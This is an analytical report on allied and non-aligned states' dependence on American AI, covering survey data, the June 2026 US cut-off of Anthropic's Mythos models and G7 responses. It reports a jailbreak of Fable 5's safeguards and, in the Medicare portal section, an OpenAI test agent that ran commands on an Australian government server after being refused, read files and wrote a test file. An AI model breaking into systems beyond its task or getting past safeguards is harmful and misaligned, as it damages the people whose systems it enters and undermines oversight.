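The survey also offers a rough check on Waltz's claim that strength by itself alarms other states. The share of respondents who named the United States as the region's most influential economic power was 15.4% in 2025 and 15.3% in 2026. Among those who named it, the share who worried about its influence rose from 43.2% to 53.8%. The share who named China also barely changed, at about 56%, but worry among them fell from 61.9% to 55.4%. Worry about each power thus changed while its perceived influence stayed nearly the same. This pattern fits Walt's view better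 than Waltz's, although the 2026 figure for worry about the United States rests on only 314 people, and economic influence is not the same as a technological lead.

Respondents also distinguished between influence and trustworthiness. Asked which country or organisation had the most political and strategic influence in the region, 40.0% named China, 29.9% the United States and 4.2% the European Union. Asked whom they trusted most to uphold international law, 13.6% named China, 22.3% the United States (down from 26.5% a year earlier) and 20.5% the European Union. Japan, which few considered the most influential, was the most trusted power, with 65.6% confident that it would "do the right thing" for the world. By the same measure, they trusted the United States (44.0%) slightly more than China (39.8%), the country they would have chosen.

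Among people who distrusted the United States, the share who said it could use its economic and military power to threaten their country's interests and sovereignty rose from 26.6% in 2025 to 35.0% in 2026. This became their most common reason for distrust, replacing the concern that domestic problems distracted the United States. Among those who distrusted China, 43.8% gave the equivalent reason.

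The institute describes its respondents as people in a position to inform or influence policy. Some certainly are, since 21% work for governments and 20% for universities, think tanks or other research institutions. But 43% work in the private sector, about 41% are under 36, and some came from commercial survey panels. Government employees make up 54% of the sample in Timor-Leste but 12% in Indonesia, so differences between countries may partly reflect who answered. The respondents are better educated and more interested in current affairs than the general public, but the sample does not represent government ministers.

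### AI, tariffs and war

Southeast Asians had many reasons unrelated to AI to think less of the United States. When the institute asked people who expected relations to improve what could spoil their good impression, 43.4% chose American sanctions, tariffs and other trade measures, about twice the share in 2025. The other options were naval patrols, interference in domestic affairs, Gaza and Taiwan. Some might have chosen trade measures because of chip restrictions, but the 2025 tariffs are a much more likely cause of such a large increase. *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, by the survey's lead author, Joanne Lin, on the institute's commentary site, Fulcrum, attributes the swing towards China to unpredictable trade policy, a more transactional approach to partners and doubts about American respect for international rules.

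The institute finished collecting answers before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026, and months before the June cut-off of American AI models, so neither event can explain the results. President Trump's threats over Greenland came in the middle of the survey and may have affected some answers.

In Europe the effects of different events are harder to separate. The European Council on Foreign Relations found in May 2026 that 11% of people across 15 countries regarded the United States as an ally, down from 22% in November 2024. The tariffs, the dispute over Greenland, the Iran war and a large advance in American AI all came between those dates, so the two figures can't show whether the AI advance made any difference. Not everyone who stopped calling the United States an ally necessarily sees it as hostile, because the council's question also lets people call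 it a "necessary partner". In Hurd's terms, someone who moves from "ally" to "necessary partner" has switched from citing shared values to citing self-interest, and may well support the same policies as before.

Opinion of the United States outside Europe moved in different directions. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Mexicans with a favourable view of the country fell from 61% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, while the share of Nigerians rose from 69% to 78%. The American lead in AI was the same for both, so the tariffs and mass deportations that Mexico faced are a more plausible reason for the difference.

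Pew also asked about AI itself in early 2025 surveys of 25 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In the median country, 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. This ranking is almost the reverse of the order in AI capability, though the EU is best known in this field for its regulation. Indians and Indonesians had more trust in their own governments to regulate AI (89% and 74%).

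The question comes closer than most to measuring legitimacy, because it asks who can be trusted to make rules rather than who builds the best systems. But it does not ask which systems people would use. An Indonesian may trust Brussels to regulate AI, rely on an American chatbot at work and want the government to run a Chinese model because it is cheap. Attitudes to a country's AI are also hard to separate from attitudes to the country itself. People who dislike the American president may say they distrust American regulators without having thought about AI.

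### What respondents prefer and what governments do

Southeast Asian governments often act differently from what survey answers in their countries suggest. The table compares rounded percentages from Lin and colleagues with decisions that required governments to give something up or make a commitment.

| Country | Would choose China, 2025 | Would choose China, 2026 | Trust the United States, 2026 | Trust China, 2026 | What the government or its operators did |
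|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 14% | 23% | 56% | 15% | gave American forces access to nine bases |
| Thailand | 56% | 55% | 39% | 40% | ordered a Chinese submarine but co-hosts a large annual exercise with American forces |
| Singapore | 47% | 66% | 15% | 37% | hosts American warships and has ordered 20 American F-35 fighters |
| Indonesia | 72% | 80% | 17% | 36% | co-hosts a large annual exercise with American forces |
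| Vietnam | 27% | 41% | 49% | 27% | let operators buy 5G equipment from Huawei and ZTE |
| Cambodia | 43% | 39% | 56% | 55% | let China finance the expansion of its main naval base |

The Philippines is the only country in the table where opinion and conduct clearly match. It is an American treaty ally in a dangerous maritime dispute with China, and the threat from China explains both. Thailand is also an American treaty ally, but its respondents lean slightly towards China and its government buys from both the United States and China.

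The gap between public opinion and government action is largest in Singapore. Only 15% of its respondents trust the United States to do the right thing, and 53% have little or no confidence in it as a security partner, yet Singapore's air force is committing to an American aircraft for decades. The government placed the orders before the recent fall in trust, so they are weak evidence of how it will react. Cancelling them, or choosing another supplier for the next large purchase, would be stronger evidence that opinion mattered. Vietnam's telecom operators signed their contracts with Huawei and ZTE in the same year that 73% of Vietnamese respondents preferred the United States to China.

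Cambodian respondents would choose the United States over China by 61% to 39%, although China is their government's main military partner. They may have answered based on which country they would like Cambodia to side with, while their government considered who would pay for a naval base. In Myanmar, 61% also chose the United States, but the generals who held power did not need to consult the sort of people who answer these surveys. Goldsmith and Horiuchi did not find that opinion mattered more in democracies in 2003, but they distrusted that result because their sample was small.

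Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia*, by Lin and her colleague Melinda Martinus, offers another reason why preferences and purchases differ. The region's governments do not expect any one partner to supply security, trade and rules together, so they take different things from different partners. If that is right, a question about which power to choose will not predict much, because governments are organising their policies so that they never have to choose.

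Dependent allies show a similar split between opinion and conduct. YouGov found that the share of Danes with a favourable view of the United States fell from 48% in August 2024 to 20% in early 2025, after President Trump renewed his demand for Greenland. In September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian long-range air-defence system over the American Patriot, but a month later it ordered 16 more F-35s, stealth fighters that have no European equivalent.

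Canadians reacted strongly to Trump's tariffs and talk of annexation in 2025. Many cancelled trips, and their return trips by car from the United States fell by about a third that spring. Mark Carney's Liberals, more than 20 points behind in January, won the April election after campaigning on resistance to Trump. In June, Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax that would have fallen mainly on large American technology companies. Carney's government dropped the tax two days later. Canadian voters were hostile to the United States and paying close attention, but their government had more to lose in the trade talks than it could raise from the tax.

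### When opinion moves a government

Salience is the best-supported condition for a government to follow public opinion. Following it should also be easier when refusing the United States has few consequences, but the evidence from 2003 suggests that this is not enough by itself. Voting against the United States at the United Nations had few consequences, yet governments' votes followed public opinion only weakly, probably because so few people paid attention to them.

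Angry voters can also prevail when a government has a lot to lose by siding with them. Turkey gave up a very large aid package in 2003 when its parliament did not approve letting in foreign troops. The vote gave deputies a single, visible chance to refuse, and most of them expected to answer to voters for longer than they would have to deal with the Bush administration. Canada's tax on technology companies did not have comparable public support, and exporters who feared losing American sales could tell the government exactly what was at risk.

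Governments also find it easier to follow public opinion when they can do so through a gesture that doesn't change their dependence. In 2003, Germany campaigned against the Iraq war but kept American bases open. Surveys predict such speeches and votes better than they predict procurement. Similarly, support for the American side fell in the NATO surveys after Sputnik, but no member left the alliance. For purchases, the available alternatives usually matter more than public opinion, as when Denmark chose a European missile and an American aircraft.

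Contracts for AI systems rarely give opponents a date and a public decision to organize against, as a parliamentary vote on stationing foreign troops does. Officials choose most of them by comparing prices, security requirements and what their staff already know, and a model often comes with office software that the ministry bought years earlier. A Dane who wants to stop relying on American companies would have trouble finding out which company's model the tax office uses. On questions this obscure, the views of senior officials should matter more than those of the public, which is an argument for elite surveys, though no study has yet linked the institute's results to later purchases.

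## Two tests of 2026: the cut-off of American models and a breach in Australia

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Three days later the G7 leaders met in France and had to say publicly what they thought of depending on American AI. In the same month an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, though Australians did not hear of it until September. These events show how several allies and one outside state, India, reacted when the United States withheld its technology, and how Australia, an ally, reacted when American technology did harm.

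### How the cut-off happened

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding security holes in software. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, in more than 15 countries. Clubic, a French technology site, cites a Financial Times list that includes France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea.

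On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026).

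The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
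|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | the general public, worldwide | a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | nobody | nobody |
| 26–30 June | nobody | a set of American organisations |
| from 1 July | the general public, worldwide | American organisations, with access for foreign partners still under discussion |

For the first two weeks the order discriminated against foreigners in law but hardly in practice, because Americans had lost access to the models too. It began to disadvantage foreigners in practice on 26 June, when the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners", all of them American, use Mythos 5 again (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Four days later the department ended the licence requirement for both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

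The loss was smaller than some reports implied. Clubic wrote that the 150 foreign and American organisations in Glasswing had lost Mythos 5, but Anthropic's 2 June announcement was about Mythos Preview, and the company said the order did not affect its other models. Most users also had a fallback that covered most of the loss, since they could keep using Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model, or buy from OpenAI. Organisations that wanted Mythos 5 to defend their networks had the most to lose, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities the shutdown had "stunted".

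### The letter and its legal basis

The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Such a letter takes effect without a published rule or a comment period. The department gave two grounds in the letter, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on the legal site Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

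Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also had to treat access over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that some legislators thought the department did not yet have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

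The letter's reach matters more to a foreign government than its legal merits. The regulation against diversion concerns a few hostile countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner, so even a hospital in Seoul needed permission. The Commerce Department acted under domestic law by writing to one company, whereas Britain's suspension of coded telegrams in 1900 at least relied on a convention that France and Germany had signed.

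### Whether the danger justified it

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking ability of the more powerful version, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave fear of foreign military intelligence as the reason. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed the government's first warnings. A source close to the company denied this, saying officials had given no details and had only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

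Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Its later tests found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If those results are right, the order denied foreigners little that they could not already get from China.

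All the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing customers every day. But it published specific claims that competitors could check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The administration's best argument would hold without this jailbreak. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because it was dangerous, then sold the same model with filters that, by its own account, someone would probably defeat one day. An official who believed Mythos could disable a bank or a power station had reason to act before the filters failed.

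As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models and a share of its computing power for testing. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to his letter of 26 June, which the Washington Examiner obtained and reported in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. OpenAI also limited access at the government's request, first releasing its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted partners.

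### What the leaders asked for at Evian

At the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, appealed to American self-interest. He said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, Japan Today reported. The credibility of a technological leader's promises depends on the threat of such lost sales, but Macron was in a weak position to make that threat because France's leading developer, Mistral, was much smaller than its American rival Anthropic. According to Semafor, Mistral was raising money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly one fortieth of Anthropic's.

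Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, and said both sides had a "mutual interest" in Europeans using the best models safely. Like her, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, did not describe the United States as a danger. He hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" and added that Europe had to catch up, The National reported.

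Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, spoke most directly about alternatives. On his way to the summit he said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to the Associated Press's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). In Dublin he had said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". A country could seek that access by building its own models or getting a better promise from Washington, and Carney seems to have wanted both.

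Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, attended as a guest. Clubic reports, without quoting him, that he shared Macron's worry about a unilateral cut-off and thought democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. His position is the closest the summit came to an outside state's view, though the sourcing is thin. India has no alliance to invoke, and Modi reportedly appealed to democracy instead. Diplomats who spoke to The National made the case for the allies differently, arguing that sharing would help keep China from catching up with American and European technology. A non-aligned government would find that argument harder to use.

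We cannot infer the views of other outside states from Modi's. Brazil and Kenya were also guests, and *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, was at Evian too. Coverage of the summit focused on G7 members, so a government's absence from that coverage does not show that it was indifferent. The summit also gives no evidence of what Indonesia, the Gulf monarchies or China thought of the order. Governments there might have drawn the opposite lesson to the allies', for instance that they had been right to keep a Chinese supplier.

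### The "trusted partners" proposal

At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed with Lutnick whether the United States could exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. These might be countries or companies, according to diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. Members would have used the models mainly to strengthen their cyber defences. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies. Clubic reports that Washington had already refused a separate exemption for Britain, one of its closest allies, which Prime Minister Keir Starmer had personally requested.

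The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability and jobs. The ban that the scheme was meant to get around then ended within two weeks, which removed much of the urgency. It is unclear what became of the proposal in the second half of the year. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the same phrase, but applied it to American organisations.

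That letter is also the best evidence on whether foreign pressure brought the models back. Lutnick attributed the exemption to safeguards and Anthropic's commitments to the American government, and he gave it to none of the foreign applicants. Macron's warning about lost customers may have helped persuade officials that a permanent ban would be too expensive, but they seem to have settled the matter with Anthropic rather than with the allies.

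A trusted-partners scheme would have left the underlying problem in place, since Washington would have decided who qualified and could have removed a member at any time. It would also have divided other countries. Chatham House expected even talk of such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

### Access, alternatives and alliance policy

The table sorts the responses at Evian. It separates what governments asked of the United States from what they were paying for themselves.

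| Government | Relation to the United States | What it asked for | Alternatives already planned or under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | ally | wider access to leading American models | replacing Zoom and Microsoft Teams in the civil service |
| Germany | ally | close coordination with Washington | shares in the EU's plans |
| European Union | most members are allies | safe use of the best models | a technology sovereignty package with large AI computing centres |
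| Canada | ally | unhindered access to AI | a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies |
| Britain | ally | an exemption, which Washington reportedly refused | none reported at the summit |
| India | non-aligned | unrestricted access for democracies | none reported at the summit |

The alternatives in the last column were not responses to the cut-off. Canada announced its plan a few days after President Trump's executive order of 2 June on AI safety testing, about a week before the ban. The European Commission also presented its package in June. The Associated Press does not give the day, but laws on cloud computing, AI and semiconductors take more than a few days to draft. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) describes the ban as a further boost to an existing agenda, which is a fair summary. To show that the ban changed policy, one would need evidence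 that a government increased a budget or moved a contract after 12 June because of it. None of the leaders' reported statements at Evian mentioned such a change.

In the reported statements, no leader threatened to change an alliance or spoke of closing a base or sharing less intelligence. This fits the behaviour of the dependent allies that sought more American protection after Sputnik. But 18 days is far too short to test whether an alliance holds, because a government needs longer than that to write a tender or replace a supplier. The models also became available again before any ally had to choose. Even a government that had privately decided to reduce its dependence would have behaved the same way at Evian.

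The June ban showed that the United States was willing to cut off access to commercial AI without exempting its allies, which a government could previously have doubted. But governments cannot tell from this one case how often to expect another ban, because it arose partly from a quarrel between the Trump administration and one company, which had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A planner in Ottawa or Delhi who had put the yearly risk at 1% should clearly raise that estimate, but whether to 5% or 30% depends mostly on how the planner expects the administration to behave.

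### The Medicare portal

Australia is a treaty ally of the United States. Early on 19 June, Australian time, six days after the American models were cut off, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. It lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. After the site refused some of its requests, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public search page, without an account or password, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails tabled in parliament.

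The OpenAI agent read parts of internal program files, listed others, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the site holds only aggregate figures. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.

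The delay in telling anyone caused more anger than the intrusion itself.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email |
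| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses it from New York |

OpenAI took twelve weeks to notify the agency and knew what had happened for at least the last four. It said it had been validating the facts. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australian officials were also slow, taking nine days to tell the prime minister's office, and an internal government briefing rated the incident as low impact.

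At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Foreign governments therefore depend on American companies both to supply these systems and to report the harm they do.

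### What Australia changed

On 10 November Albanese published 18 recommendations from a review he had ordered in September, and said the government accepted all of them. The report behind them stayed secret. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to keep their models from causing harm. The published review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

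Ministers' promises went further than the review. They announced a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent tests of their models or failed to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government plans to legislate in 2027. It was already working on national AI standards before it disclosed the breach, but the breach probably made compulsory reporting much harder to oppose. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October hearing that they would welcome compulsory reporting. Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

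These measures apply to companies and not to the United States. Albanese took his "extreme concern" to Altman, while the leaders at Evian had taken theirs to Lutnick. The difference makes sense because the American government had ordered the cut-off, but nobody suggested that it had sent an agent to look up Australian medical statistics. OpenAI had not intended the break-in either. Walt's theory would predict a mild reaction, since it gives great weight to perceived intentions. But the small amount of harm could also explain a mild reaction, so this case cannot show which factor mattered. A better test would be a case in which an agent shut down a hospital, or in which the American government stopped a company from cooperating with the investigation.

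The breach is also weaker evidence about the American lead than the cut-off is. Kwon described the intrusion as "not super-sophisticated", and the portal was an old system that the government wanted to retire. A weaker model from another country might have managed it. Australia was exposed because it ran a badly protected website while companies were releasing thousands of agents onto the internet, and it would have been just as exposed if the American and Chinese laboratories had been equally advanced.

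Australia's ministers concluded that they needed more contact with American developers. Marles said that the country could not run away from AI, and that one of the review's central recommendations was to engage with the leading companies. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wanted the government to use AI to find holes in its own systems before anyone else did. The best models for that work are American, and the June order had covered one of them. The breach, though caused by an American system, therefore gave Australia another reason to want access to such systems.

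Australian security agencies have also proposed letting companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia, to gain "access and influence". Data centres there might give Canberra bargaining power, as they did for the United Arab Emirates. But they would not by themselves have protected Australian users in June, because the order required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it.

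## What outside states and dependent allies are doing about AI

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department chose the companies whose AI systems American diplomats will offer to foreign governments, and China ratified a treaty creating an AI organisation in Shanghai. Many governments elsewhere had begun spending on AI well before either country developed its offer, and few have treated the offers as a choice between sides.

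### The American offer

A July 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI, a single package of everything from chips to finished applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium of companies to cover hardware, data handling, models, security and applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the model. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the hardware or the model, but only for its own country. For example, the French company Mistral could in principle provide the model in a package for France, but not in one for Morocco.

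These conditions apply to sellers, so a government could buy an American package for its hospitals and use Huawei equipment elsewhere, although an export licence might add further terms. But no Chinese-controlled company may work on the American package, even as a local installer. The department also told applicants that their case would be stronger in markets where buyers were choosing between American and Chinese technology. A government that is still talking to Huawei may therefore get more American attention than one that has already ruled it out.

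Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, some of which head several consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and that the companies will get faster export licence reviews and referrals for federal financing. A second phase, for single deals that need only some of the layers, was due to open on 30 November. Selection does not come with a contract,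 so it is too early to say whether foreign governments want the packages.

The June cut-off of American models caused worry at the G7 summit, and the offer does little to address it. The offer's listed benefits go to the sellers. They include no promise that a buyer's supply will continue, and selection does not guarantee even the first export licence.

The United States may demand more loyalty from members of a separate initiative, Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI models. It had 24 signatories by September, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that governments could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's new organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined in addition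 to Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and its wording could also cover a joint project between, say, Japan and Germany. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

### The Chinese offer

China's most useful offer comes from its companies, which let anyone download many of their best models. Renting those models is also cheap. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* compares DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at $5. GPT-5.5 costs about 36 times as much, though it is more capable. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, American models' share of tokens fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. Large organisations often buy directly from the companies that make the models, so this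 figure is weak evidence of what ministries use.

No treaty guarantees the supply of free models, which depends on the companies' commercial plans and Beijing's continued approval. Alibaba, for instance, has released many open models but kept its largest Qwen3 model closed.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), a Chinese government initiative, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia among them. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African members. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed. Vietnam, Brunei, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania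 joined on 31 July, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. A Chinese spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it and that there were 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree approving the agreement, so the two may have been confused.

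WAICO is supposed to help members share technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research. None of these accounts mentions a budget, a stock of chips or a right to use any particular model. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November, called for every country to have affordable access to models and computing power, which suggests that membership does not already provide it. At this stage, governments give up little by joining and gain little beyond goodwill in Beijing.

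### What governments are buying and building

The table shows how ten governments have responded. The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they indicate scale but can't be used to rank the governments.

| Government | Kind of state | Money | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | outside state | about $1.25 billion over five years from 2024 | more than 38,000 subsidised AI chips, and national models from the start-up Sarvam |
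| Malaysia | outside state | 2 billion ringgit (about $0.5 billion) planned for a national AI cloud | a mainly American supply of advanced chips, after a retreat from a Huawei project |
| Singapore | outside state | over S$1 billion for AI research, 2025–30 | regional-language models built on American and Chinese weights |
| United Arab Emirates | outside state that relies on American forces | $30 billion for the first phase of its AI campus, much of it from companies | licence-free access to American chips, and its own smaller models |
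| Brazil | outside state | 23 billion reais (about $4 billion), 2024–28 | no model near the frontier |
| Switzerland | neutral outside state | 20 million francs, 2025–28, plus time on a public supercomputer | Apertus, a fully open model |
| European Union | mostly dependent allies | up to €10 billion in public funds for large computing centres | a tender, with the first centres due around mid-2028 |
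| Japan | dependent ally | about ¥1 trillion over five years | models due around 2028 and 2030 |
| South Korea | dependent ally | about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in 2026 | several competitive national models |
| Canada | dependent ally | C$2 billion for computing power, from 2024 | subsidised capacity, some of it in an American-run data centre |

The Emirates have gone furthest in aligning with one supplier, having given up Chinese partners for American chips, but they kept a fallback. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on open weights from Alibaba. The university later replaced the Chinese base with one of its own. The country thus used Chinese technology to reduce its reliance on American models while coming to rely more on American chips.

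The European Union also moved closer to the United States in late June 2026, when it joined Pax Silica despite France's initial opposition. It did so even though Washington had cut off access to Anthropic's newest models that month. The cut-off evidently did not stop the EU from signing, but the timing does not show that it pushed Europe towards Washington, because the negotiations must have begun earlier.

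Singapore is the most open about using both American and Chinese AI. Its public research programme, AI Singapore, trains models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. Early versions adapted weights from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 the programme added one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore has also signed Pax Silica. Because the programme adapts existing models instead of training from scratch, it can switch base models fairly cheaply if its American or Chinese suppliers become a problem.

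Malaysia found that such a policy has limits. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. American officials objected, and within days the government said the system was not a state project. That July Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exporting advanced American chips. Indonesia, however, has been able to join WAICO and host a $1.7 billion Microsoft investment. Washington seems to object more to using Chinese chips in a national AI system than to signing a Chinese treaty.

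India uses nearly every approach at once. It signed Pax Silica in February 2026, funds its own models, and said in 2025 that it would run DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers to keep the data in the country. Microsoft and Google have announced $32.5 billion of investment there, about 26 times the budget of the government's AI mission. India's dependence on American technology may therefore grow largely through private investment, whatever the government decides about models.

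Brazil has a larger public plan than India and has joined WAICO. The plan's aims included one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. That was ambitious in 2024 and is much harder now that a few American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### What a national model protects against

Switzerland's Apertus is the cheapest of these projects, and the most independent in that anyone can inspect or rebuild it. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code. It performs well below the frontier, so it is a poor replacement for the leader's best model (a low *f* in the earlier calculation). But it could still cover a good part of the loss from a cut-off for simple work such as translation and summaries (a low *r*).

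South Korea has the more ambitious goal of developing competitive models of its own. According to Brookings, the South Korean science ministry counted eight Korean models on Epoch AI's list of notable models from 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. The government runs a contest in which teams lose their funding if their models fall behind or are not original enough. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, partly because Naver's model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The originality rule makes more sense as a way to build Korean expertise than as protection only against losing access to American AI, which might not require excluding Chinese components.

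Japan is betting on AI for robots and factories. Its Noetra project has 44 investors and plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Apertus also ran on Nvidia chips, and so do most of India's subsidised services. These national models offer decent protection against a sudden cut-off, because they would keep working if an order like that of June 2026 blocked access to American models. They offer poor protection against a long US embargo on chips, since existing clusters would keep running but the next generation of models would suffer.

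An ally that funds its own AI developer can still depend on an American company to run the data centre. Canada's government gave the Canadian developer Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in Canada, but CoreWeave, an American company, operates the data centre. An American order to CoreWeave could therefore affect the servers even though they are in Canada.

### Pooling and chokepoints

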